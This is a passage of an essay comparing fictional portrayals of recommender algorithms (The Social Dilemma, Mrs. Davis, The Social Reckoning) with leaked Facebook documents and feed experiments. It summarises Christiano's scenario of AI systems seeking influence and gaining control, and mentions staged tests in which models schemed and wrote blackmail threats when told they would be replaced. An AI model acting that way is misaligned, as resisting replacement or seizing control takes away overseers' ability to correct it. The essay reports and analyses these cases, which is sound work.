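However, his essay also describes recommender behavior that looks like foresight. Recommenders sometimes show a user an unfamiliar kind of post, which is riskier than showing more of the same, to learn whether the user likes it. He adds that this may also lead the user to develop new interests, and that TikTok is known for it. Such experiments are much milder than tampering, but they too give up a likely click now for a possible gain later.

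### Getting what you can measure

In March 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described harm of this undramatic kind on a much larger scale. In *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), he says that failure will probably not resemble the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, because a vote is easy to measure. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes the first kind of task easier much faster than the second. Christiano therefore expects companies, police forces and legislatures to get better and better at raising profits, reported safety and apparent success, until these have little to do with what people wanted. There may never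 be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Feeds are at most an early and minor example of this, and the post doesn't analyze any. Its second half describes how training could accidentally produce systems that seek influence for themselves, which are much more like villains. Christiano therefore doesn't think the story is most likely to begin with a malicious machine, but he accepts that it could end with one.

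His readers then had much the same argument that critics later had about the control room. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the post's mild language misled people. He thought a Vox article about it had missed that the machines end up in control of armed force, and he argued that saying so plainly would help readers understand the outcome. Christiano admitted that he had miscommunicated the end state. But he said that by the time robot armies appear it is far too late, and that picturing them leads people to underestimate the problem's difficulty. Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that any single vivid story could stick in readers' minds and crowd out the other risks.

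### Goal, foresight, malice and unity

Having a goal is the trait of fictional recommenders with the best technical support. A real recommender acts to increase a number and adapts when a user changes, which makes the intentional stance useful. But the company chooses that number. Kartheiser's characters can consider whether the feed is good for Ben, whereas a program can take this into account only if somebody adds it to the reward.

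Whether a recommender plans ahead depends on how it is trained. The three men hold back the Extreme Center videos and lead with the news about Ana, so they are planning at least one step ahead. Reinforcement learning could produce a sequence like that, but a myopic ranking program could produce it only by chance. A company could show the public which description fits its feed by publishing what it rewards and how much it discounts the future, which would be more informative than saying its algorithm isn't "mad".

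None of this work supports the idea that recommenders act out of malice. Even the program that provoked left-wing users with right-wing articles had only six counts as input, and neither those counts nor its reward recorded whether anyone was harmed. A malicious character also suggests the wrong remedy, because it implies that replacing him with someone kinder would solve the problem. Carroll's team got better results by changing what the software was rewarded for.

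Unity is the most complicated of the four. Narayanan is right that no single program runs a platform, but a system can behave as if it had a goal without being a single program. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the far-sighted behavior came from combining short-sighted learners with a procedure for choosing among them. On a real platform, employees do part of the choosing when they read test results and decide what to launch.

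## What company documents and field experiments showed, 2021 to 2026

Facebook's employees also used test results to choose between versions of a feed. The public learned in detail how they did this in September 2021, from thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied and given to *The Wall Street Journal*. Some of the documents concerned a ranking change announced in January 2018, when Facebook said its News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive viewing.

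### Thirty points for a comment

Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) described Facebook's scoring in their *Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Before any multipliers, 34 substantial comments (1,020 points) outweighed 1,000 likes.

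According to *The Washington Post*'s report on the documents, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Facebook's ranking began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. An employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, the month *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

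According to Chavalarias and colleagues, the leaked documents showed that after 2018 exchanges between users became more confrontational and misinformation spread more widely. Political parties told Facebook that they felt forced to "skew negative" in their posts, and that this was pushing them toward more extreme policies. The parties were adapting to the algorithm's target, much as YouTube's creators had when they made lurid thumbnails.

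In its rebuttal of the film, Facebook cited the same change as evidence of good faith because it had cut use by 50 million hours a day. Mark Zuckerberg first gave investors that figure on January 31, 2018, and linked it to showing fewer viral videos in the previous quarter, so most of the drop probably came before the new scoring took effect. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users, so the drop was about two minutes a day for each. Even if the company gave up that time willingly, it had only replaced time spent with another proxy. Comments and reshares had been declining during 2017, so it had a business reason to reward them.

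### The people who set the weights

Some of Facebook's staff proposed corrections. The company had already removed a component that boosted posts people were likely to reshare in long chains, but only for posts about politics and health. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, gave Zuckerberg proposals that included removing it more widely. Hagey and Horwitz report that she told colleagues he was open to testing the idea, but that the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

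The ranking software added up points, and nothing in the documents suggests that it schemed or pursued anger for its own sake. People were responsible for the harm. Employees proposed the weights, other employees measured and recorded the side effects, and a chief executive decided how much engagement he would give up to reduce them. They could cause this harm without wanting angrier politics.

The documents support parts of several stories. "Smithereens" accurately shows that a department works toward targets and that a product can drift away from what its makers intended. Its founder's claim that he can do nothing looks weaker, since Zuckerberg's answer to Stepanov helped determine what more than a billion people would see. The leaders in *The Circle* want the outcome they get, whereas Facebook's leaders tolerated a side effect. The control room in *The Social Dilemma* includes a figure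 who wonders whether the feed is good for Ben, but nobody like Stepanov or Zuckerberg.

The internal documents are limited as evidence because Haugen chose them out of a belief that the company was doing harm, and many record what employees believed rather than what they had proved. Facebook had argued in its rebuttal that polarization existed long before online platforms. To find out how much a feed adds to it, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure the effect.

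### Turning the algorithm off

The largest early field study took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns both. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the main experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They randomly selected some of the more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform, replaced their ranked feed with a chronological one, and surveyed them over about three months.

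People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources on both. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

A companion experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the ranking on but cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of its 23,377 participants. These users saw more from the other political side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims.

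The results on time spent support the portrayal of Engagement, the control room character whose job is to keep Ben scrolling. The attitude results count against the political half of Ben's story, at least as an account of what three months of a ranked feed does to an average adult. However, the participants had already used ranked feeds for years. Their friends still used them, and could pass on angry posts in conversation.

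### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected for 806 users in February 2023 with those they would otherwise have seen. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

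The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If ratings of anger follow a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

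Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. This is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they value, and it is a real-world counterpart to the question of whether the feed is good for Ben.

When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them, anger and hostility declined, but mostly because the new order removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. This result fits *The Every*, in which the public shares the blame with the company, better than it fits *The Social Dilemma*.

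The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the feelings last. It also can't show that Twitter favored extremists. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment on about two million users, in which Twitter's own researchers and outside academics found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. They found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups, which would presumably have included the film's Extreme Center.

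### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to change its feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X's feed before 1,256 participants saw it (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025).

A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After participants had used an unchanged feed for three days, one experiment moved flagged posts far down for a week, and another added more of them. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed the same.

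*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, reports a field experiment on X. People shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people shown more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The preprint compares these shifts to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. The margins of error were wide, and the warming could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this effect had faded by the post-experiment survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

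Hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts in general drew more than others. The preprint found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent when hostile posts changed position in the feed. This makes the control room less convincing, since the men there gain Ben's attention by showing him extremist content. A company might be able to remove some of the hostility without losing much engagement.

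*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility on a larger scale. Over six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that showed them Facebook, Reddit and X with either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. One alternative moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from reliable sources.

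Across all five, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of a line of 100 people by about one place. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly toward their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

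Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms have not necessarily found the best compromise between profit and social benefit. They expect larger effects if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, though nobody has tested this, because creators would adapt and the change would also reach phones, whereas the extension worked only on desktop computers. For now, their results suggest that a founder like the one in "Smithereens" could do more than he admits, but that it would improve things only a little.

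### Turning the algorithm on

The null results on Facebook and Instagram came from taking the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological one, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and half of those were assigned to the algorithmic one.

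| Among people who had been using the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of opinions about policy and current events. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

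Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news outlets. Some users began following conservative activists they found this way, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Turning the algorithm off therefore leaves part of its influence in place, which may help explain the null results at Meta.

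Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed differed from the rest in other ways. They were older and better educated, and may also have differed in less visible ways, such as wanting more control. The researchers adjusted for the traits they had measured but couldn't rule out the influence of those they hadn't.

This is the best experimental support for part of Ben's story, in which Growth finds him a new vlogger and Ben keeps watching. A recommender can introduce someone to a political account, which then stays in their feed because they chose to follow it. The film presents only the introduction as the cause. The experiment doesn't establish why X's feed favored conservative posts. Engagement may explain it, since posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, but the results would look much the same if someone at the company had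 chosen to favor those posts.

The effect of a chronological feed on engagement may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used records of whom people had retweeted to simulate a switch to a chronological feed. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months.

### Echo chambers without the ranking

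If ranking explains only part of the trouble, ordinary behavior might explain more. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this on a small artificial platform. Its 500 users were language-model programs, each with a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

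The simulated users soon separated by party, and about 92% of links connected users from the same party. The most-followed tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users got slightly more attention, but the correlation was only about 0.1, so partisanship accounted for around 1% of the variation in follower counts.

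This basic version had no model predicting each user's response, but it still filled half of every timeline with strangers' posts, chosen largely because many others had reposted them. A variant that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test of what happens without ranking. In that variant, the most popular user averaged 56 followers instead of 203, so ranking by popularity had caused much of the inequality. But users separated by party just as strongly, and extreme users gained an even larger advantage.

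"Nosedive" is the closest dramatization of this. The artificial platform divided through many small decisions about whom to follow, without any scheming. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how partisans behave online, so the programs may have reproduced a stereotype. Hiding users' profiles from one another made little difference, which suggests that the separation didn't depend on seeing a label, but it doesn't rule out the stereotype.

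Larooij and Törnberg tried four other changes. The most successful change promoted posts that showed empathy and reasoning. It lowered the share of same-party links only to about 87%, and it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

### Extreme videos on YouTube

Ben becomes absorbed in extremist videos, so research on YouTube is the most relevant to his story. Li and Gao cite a 2020 audit by Ribeiro and colleagues that traced paths to radical material through recommended channels. Such paths show that viewers could reach this material, but not how many do.

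Later researchers tracked actual viewers. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of this research, people often reached extreme channels through links on other sites and their own subscriptions. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023), for example, tracked 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. People who didn't subscribe to such channels rarely saw recommendations for them.

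These findings count heavily against the scene in which Engagement picks the Extreme Center for Ben, who has shown no interest in it. They don't settle what happened before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to promote less borderline material, because Chen's team collected its data after that change. YouTube's recommender may also have kept recommending such material to resentful viewers once they had subscribed. That would be a real harm, but unlike Ben, those viewers were already interested in the material.

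### Ben's path, step by step

| Step in Ben's story | Evidence from real feeds | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| The feed keeps him on his phone | Strong on Facebook and Instagram, and usually true on X | Adults in general |
| It shows him angrier politics than he wants | Good, for Twitter in 2023 | Users on both the left and the right |
| It introduces him to an extreme movement | Weak; most viewers of such videos seek them out | Mainly people who are already resentful |
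| He starts to follow activists | One experiment on X, with a small effect | People new to the algorithm, who followed more conservatives |
| His opinions change | Small changes on X, none detected on Facebook or Instagram | Mainly Republicans and independents |
| He grows more hostile to the other side | Small changes when researchers move hostile posts, none from switching the whole algorithm on or off | Adults in both parties |
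| He gives up soccer and joins a rally that turns violent | None from these experiments | Unknown |

The film gives Ben a 62.3% chance of long-term engagement with the Extreme Center. The nearest measured figure, from the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, is much lower. Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed led about one additional person in 27 to follow any conservative account, and most such accounts are not extreme.

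These experiments measure averages, so a story about one boy could still be true of somebody. Suppose a feed radicalized one user in 10,000. Even if all 4,965 participants in the X study had used that feed, there would be about a 60% chance that it radicalized none of them, and the averages would hardly change if it radicalized one. At the same rate, a feed with 200 million users would radicalize 20,000 people like Ben. The experiments could not detect an effect that rare.

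They also tell us little about anyone Ben's age, since the researchers recruited adults.

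## Later characters: from Al-G Rhythm to The Social Reckoning, 2021 to 2026

In the family film *Space Jam: A New Legacy*, which Warner Bros. released in July 2021, an algorithm named Al-G Rhythm kidnaps a boy. Don Cheadle plays Al-G Rhythm, an artificial intelligence that exists in the studio's computers, and the basketball player LeBron James plays himself.

### Al-G Rhythm and Yesss

Al-G Rhythm plans to scan James and insert him into Warner's films. James tells two studio executives the idea is terrible. Al-G, who had hoped the plan would make him famous, pulls James and his son Dom into the computers. Dom would rather design video games than play basketball, and his father has never accepted this. Al-G praises the boy's game and turns him against his father. To get them both out, James has to win a match under the rules of Dom's game, with Bugs Bunny and the other Looney Tunes on his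 team.

Al-G most resembles a recommender in how he wins Dom over. He notices what the boy likes and offers him more of it, and so holds his attention better than his father does. Ben's story in *The Social Dilemma* follows much the same outline. But Al-G acts out of wounded vanity, and he disappears once the Looney Tunes win, so nobody at the studio has to change how it chooses films.

The film also conveniently lets Warner Bros. put James and his teammates into the studio's old films while attributing the bad idea to software. Critics mostly disliked the film, many for this reason, and it won three Golden Raspberry awards.

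Three years earlier, Disney's *Ralph Breaks the Internet* (2018) had portrayed a similar program as friendly. Yesss, voiced by Taraji P. Henson, is the head algorithm of a video site called BuzzzTube and decides what to promote there. Ralph, an arcade-game character, needs $27,001 to pay for a steering wheel on eBay. He makes videos imitating whatever is already popular, Yesss promotes them, and BuzzzTube converts the hearts that viewers give him into money. When he reads the insults in the comments, she is kind to him and says she should have warned him.

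Ralph is a fair portrait of a creator adapting to a score. Yesss is less informative, because the audience learns as little about ranking from her warmth as from Al-G's spite. Both traits come from what the plots needed, a helper in her case and an opponent in his. No character in *Ralph Breaks the Internet* asks what BuzzzTube gains from all those hearts.

The film does contain a good example of harm that nobody intended, though it doesn't involve Yesss. Ralph releases a virus into an online racing game because he wants his friend Vanellope to get bored with it and come home. The virus has no motives of its own and simply looks for flaws and copies them. It copies Ralph's fear of losing Vanellope, and soon thousands of needy Ralphs are chasing her across the internet.

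### Mrs. Davis and the holy grail of customer satisfaction

*Mrs. Davis*, an eight-part series by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, premiered on Peacock in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. In the series, most people on Earth use and love an algorithm called Mrs. Davis, which talks to them through earpieces, advises them and sends them on small quests. Users who do well earn wings that other users can see.

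Sister Simone (Betty Gilpin), a nun who hates the algorithm, refuses to wear an earpiece, so strangers repeat the algorithm's words to her. They call it "she", but Simone insists on "it". The algorithm offers to shut itself down if she finds and destroys the Holy Grail. It also tells her that its users are more engaged when they hear what they want to hear than when they hear the truth.

For most of the series, viewers naturally wonder what Mrs. Davis wants. It might want to be rid of a rival religion, or it might have some private interest in Simone. Viewers who wonder this are taking what Dennett called the intentional stance, which is hard to avoid because the algorithm bargains, flatters and seems to know Simone well.

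In the last episode Simone meets Joy, the programmer who wrote the original code as an app for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chain of sports bars that serve chicken wings. The chain didn't want it, so Joy released it to the public with traces of its first purpose still inside. The wings were originally chicken wings, and the code described complete customer satisfaction as the company's holy grail, which the algorithm took literally.

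This explanation accounts for the same behavior without assuming that the program has a mind. A program built to satisfy customers would tell them pleasant things and give them rewards, and its obsession with a sacred relic comes from a marketing cliché. *The Social Dilemma* makes this correction only in a passing remark by Justin Rosenstein, whereas *Mrs. Davis* lets its audience believe in a character for hours before showing that the belief was largely unnecessary.

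The joke about the Grail is less accurate than the rest. A recommender raises whatever metric its engineers reward, and a slogan in the code would not change which metric that is. Software that follows written instructions could misread a slogan, so the mistake is more plausible for a chatbot than for a feed. The series also leaves out the profit motive. The sports bars turned the app down and nobody appears to profit from Mrs. Davis, so the story has no equivalent of the managers who keep a harmful target because it is profitable. Simone therefore only has to ask the algorithm to turn itself off, and it does.

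Critics generally admired the series, including its silliness. It is odd in one respect as a lesson about imagined minds, because Simone's other major relationship is with Jesus, who is real in the story.

### Four billionaires in the snow

Jesse Armstrong, creator of the television series *Succession*, left the talking algorithm out of *Mountainhead*, a satire HBO released on May 31, 2025. Four rich friends spend a weekend in a Utah mansion. One of them, Venis "Ven" Parish (Cory Michael Smith), owns a social network called Traam and has rushed out new features that let users make and spread convincing fakes. The men learn of riots and failing governments from news on their phones.

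Ven could withdraw the features, but he refuses when the President calls to ask for limits. Unlike Billy Bauer in "Smithereens", he doesn't claim that there is nothing he can do. His friends' interests help to explain why the features stay. Jeff (Ramy Youssef) owns a company whose software can detect the fakes, so he gets richer as the chaos gets worse. Randall (Steve Carell) has incurable cancer and hopes that Ven's ventures will lead to a way for him to outlive his body. Hugo, the host, is less wealthy than the others, at $521 million, and wants them to invest in his meditation app.

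The men have their own score, their net worth, which they write on their chests in lipstick and use to rank themselves. Randall is furious when Jeff overtakes him. The score is cruder than Lacie's rating in "Nosedive", and what the men do to raise it harms people outside the house.

Up to this point, *Mountainhead* is close to the company documents, in which leaders tolerate a side effect because they would lose something by removing it. Then three of the friends discuss taking over the world and try to murder Jeff for his company. As in *The Every*, the story turns to violence instead of a more ordinary failure. But the plotters are inept. They bungle two attempts, settle for a contract and lose interest in their coups by breakfast. Linda Holmes of NPR thought Armstrong's harshest criticism was showing how unremarkable these men are apart from their money.

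About three quarters of critics liked the film. Its drawback as an account of Traam is that it never explains how a fake video gets from one user to millions, since the plot needs only the features, the news and the four men.

### What The Social Reckoning shows of the ranking

Aaron Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network* (2010) about the founding of Facebook, wrote and directed a second film about the company, *The Social Reckoning*, which opened in the United States on October 9, 2026. Mikey Madison plays Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents in 2021, and Jeremy Allen White plays Jeff Horwitz, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who received them. Jeremy Strong plays Mark Zuckerberg.

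*How to reckon with Aaron Sorkin's Facebook follow-up The Social Reckoning* (Olcese, 2026) describes the film's opening, in which two Black police officers stop to check on a white woman whose car has overheated, and the encounter turns ugly. The woman, Kaylee, is a former friend of Haugen's who held progressive views until she joined a white supremacist group on Facebook. Haugen looks into the company's systems to find out how this happened. According to *The Social Reckoning Doesn’t Reckon With Much Of Anything* (Bui, 2026), she finds signs that the algorithm has radicalized a large portion of its users. The film traces the trouble to an algorithm that Facebook adopted in 2018 to increase engagement, according to *‘The Social Reckoning’ Confronts the Chaos of the 2020s in Chilling Fashion* (Siede, 2026).

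The date and motive are right, but the scale is doubtful. In May 2020 the *Journal* reported on an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, which found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups. This supports Kaylee's story better than the feed experiments support Ben's, because suggesting groups is separate from ranking posts and those experiments didn't test it. But 64% is a share of joins, not of users. If one user in 1,000 had joined such a group, the tools would account for 64 people in every 100,000, a very small portion of Facebook's users, though still a great many people.

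Sorkin's film has no control room, so the audience learns about the algorithm mainly through employees who try to tell someone about it. *“Hot or Not” Dorm Room Zuck* (Steinhorn, 2026) recounts a scene in which Haugen waits with her notecards to speak at a company-wide meeting in 2019, but a public relations executive ends the meeting before she reaches the microphone. Later, she and her colleagues explain to Zuckerberg that the ranking amplifies hate speech and divisive posts. He rejects their proposed changes and ends the presentation early.

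This scene shows the executive missing from *The Social Dilemma*, but it makes him simpler than he is in the record. When Anna Stepanov's team approached the real Zuckerberg in 2020, his answer depended on how much engagement Facebook would lose. A refusal is easier to film, but this condition is more revealing, because a reasonable-sounding executive could set it in every meeting for years without ever feeling that he had chosen the harm.

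The film rearranges time as well. Haugen told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, that it is "inspired by" her story and not "based on" it. She came forward about nine months after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, but Sorkin interweaves the two. In the film, the riot interrupts Zuckerberg as he rehearses for a Senate hearing. He freezes, then gives in to his advisers and blocks Donald Trump's account. Cutting between Haugen's findings and the riot suggests that the findings explain the riot. Sorkin had said in 2024 that he blamed Facebook for January 6, and viewers could easily leave believing the same without having heard an argument for it.

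### Playing a man as a machine

Strong plays Zuckerberg as a man who resembles software, whereas Vincent Kartheiser played software as three men in *The Social Dilemma*. Bui compares Strong's Zuckerberg to "a cross between a Bond villain and a robot trying to be human". Siede admires the "robotic megalomania", and Cadwalladr, who appeared in *The Great Hack* as a reporter, sees a total lack of empathy.

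Portraying Zuckerberg as a man without feelings makes sense as an image of a company that pursues a number. But it makes him seem like an exception, while the documents describe ordinary people making trade-offs. Sorkin has said that he explores Zuckerberg's motives less here than in the first film. Bui thought the character came alive only when an adviser provoked him into showing anger and emotion. Sorkin loosely modeled the adviser, a former Facebook investor, on Roger McNamee, who was interviewed in *The Social Dilemma*.

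Bahr (2026), in *‘The Social Reckoning’ is classic Aaron Sorkin*, called the film a "David and Goliath story", and its working title during production was *Goliath*. The comparison suits a whistleblower better than a ranking formula, because Goliath is defeated, while Facebook still controlled the formula after Haugen testified. Whitney (2026), in *The Social Reckoning is ploddingly obsolete*, objected to the film's final title for a similar reason, asking what reckoning Zuckerberg had ever faced.

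Critics were divided. Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews, counted 54% of 277 reviews as positive. A common complaint was that the film came too late to tell anyone anything new. Goldberg (2026), in *The Social Reckoning Has Aaron Sorkin Out of His Depth*, wrote that Sorkin is "apparently the last person to realize" that websites enrage people to raise engagement. Siede thought its conclusions would shock nobody who had been paying attention, and called it a film for dads who don't quite understand how algorithms work. Turner (2026), in *Off the Mark*, wanted more scenes of people poring over documents and piecing them together. Such scenes might have taught that audience more, and could have shown what a comment was worth and who decided it.

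A few reviewers valued the film as an explanation. In his review, *The Social Reckoning*, Eggert was glad he could now skip his usual tirade when people ask why he deleted his Facebook and Instagram accounts. In *Social Reckoning is media literacy with a $30m budget*, Whitelaw (2026) argued that bad reviews hardly mattered, because the film's real purpose was to get the public to leave Meta. At a London press screening, he found leaflets on the seats urging viewers to "get angry".

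The film had grossed $18.3 million worldwide by early December. At $10 a ticket, that is fewer than two million people, a small fraction of the audience for *The Social Dilemma*. The comparison is a little unfair, since Netflix subscribers paid nothing extra and could watch at home. Still, it suggests that by 2026 the public no longer felt much need to see this harm dramatized.

Meta, which had published a rebuttal of *The Social Dilemma*, did not respond to a request for comment on Sorkin's trailer in June, according to The Executive Brief's *Sorkin’s “The Social Reckoning” turns Haugen’s Senate claims into a Zuckerberg reckoning*. The article also quotes Sorkin telling cinema owners that "there isn't a life that Facebook's algorithm hasn't touched".

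### "First contact"

By then, the best-known interviewees from *The Social Dilemma* had turned their attention to generative AI. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called "The A.I. Dilemma". They described social media, where AI chose among things that people had made, as humanity's "first contact" with AI, and said that humanity had lost. They described the second contact as being with chatbots and image generators, which make things themselves.

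The comparison is useful where it concerns companies. One rule in the talk is that a technology that confers power starts a race, which ends badly unless somebody coordinates the competitors. Feeds fit this rule reasonably well, because a company that stopped pursuing engagement risked losing users to one that didn't. Each company therefore had a reason to continue, even if all of them would have preferred to stop.

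In science fiction, however, "first contact" normally means a meeting with aliens, who arrive from elsewhere with their own plans. Facebook's ranking came from an office in California, where employees chose the weights. The phrase also puts all of humanity on the same side of the encounter, including the shareholders who profited from the ranking.

Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, recalls in Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* that seeing *The Social Dilemma* and then talking to Harris led him to make a documentary about AI. He says social media was "sort of like the baby AI" and "our first contact with it". Kwan produced the documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which features Harris as a central figure and opened on March 27, 2026.

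Kwan describes the film as relying on interviews with the people most afraid of AI and the people most excited by it, so it has less need of an actor to play the software. Unlike *The Social Dilemma*, it includes serving executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Kwan nevertheless says nobody should trust such companies as they stand. Den of Geek found the film surprisingly even-handed and accessible.

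Harris still personifies the algorithm. He tells the magazine that he took little interest in the risks of advanced AI in 2013 because social media was already a "runaway rogue AI". He then says that newer models have schemed and resorted to blackmail when told they would be shut down. The two descriptions sound alike, but the second has much better support. A feed that maximized engagement was doing what its company had asked, so "rogue" is the wrong word for it. In the blackmail tests, which researchers staged, a model read that someone was about to replace it and wrote a threat, though people can argue about whether it wanted anything.

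Chatbots also don't need an actor like Kartheiser to speak for them, because the companies that sell them already give them names and manners and have them say "I".

Kwan and Harris both put most of the blame on incentives. Harris adds that his friends from his Stanford dormitory who started Instagram didn't intend to make a generation anxious and depressed. In his telling, well-meaning people built software that went rogue, which is close to what Pankova disliked about *The Social Dilemma*.

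## Experiments on how human-like descriptions change blame and understanding, 2020 to 2026

Pankova complained that the control room in The Social Dilemma draws blame away from the people who built the real software. The filmmakers defended their approach on the film's website, writing that they wanted to bring the algorithms to life and give viewers "a new way to see and understand" the platforms. Both are predictions about audiences, and psychologists have tested both kinds, mostly with short written descriptions instead of films.

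### Credit for an AI artist

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had produced it with a program trained on old paintings, and told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Obvious received all the money, though it had apparently reused code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used a story based on this case to test how describing AI as a creator affects credit and responsibility.

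In the main experiment, about 320 people read one of two accounts of how an AI artwork was made. One described the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and the other described it as an artist itself. People who read the second account held the AI more responsible, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and the human artist less responsible, by about 0.4. They also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, by about 0.35. They gave the technologist a larger share of $400,000 in awards or fines, and the artist a smaller one. The pattern was similar whether the artwork sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law.

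The technologist's result is awkward for Pankova, because giving the AI a personality shifted responsibility from the person who used the software to the person who invented it. A social media company does both, so the experiment can't show whether a personified feed would help or hurt its reputation.

### A fun-loving guy called Tony

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) contains the scenario most like a recommender. In this experiment, 101 people read about Videy, a company whose AI showed violent and obscene videos to young children. In the story, a mother found her 3-year-old repeatedly watching a cartoon in which an escalator's machinery traps a woman. One group read that the AI was called Tony, had "situational awareness", could make intentional decisions and liked to play guitar. The other group read only about "the AI" or "the algorithm". Each person then divided 100% of the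 responsibility among five parties.

| Average share of responsibility | Unnamed AI | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| The government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

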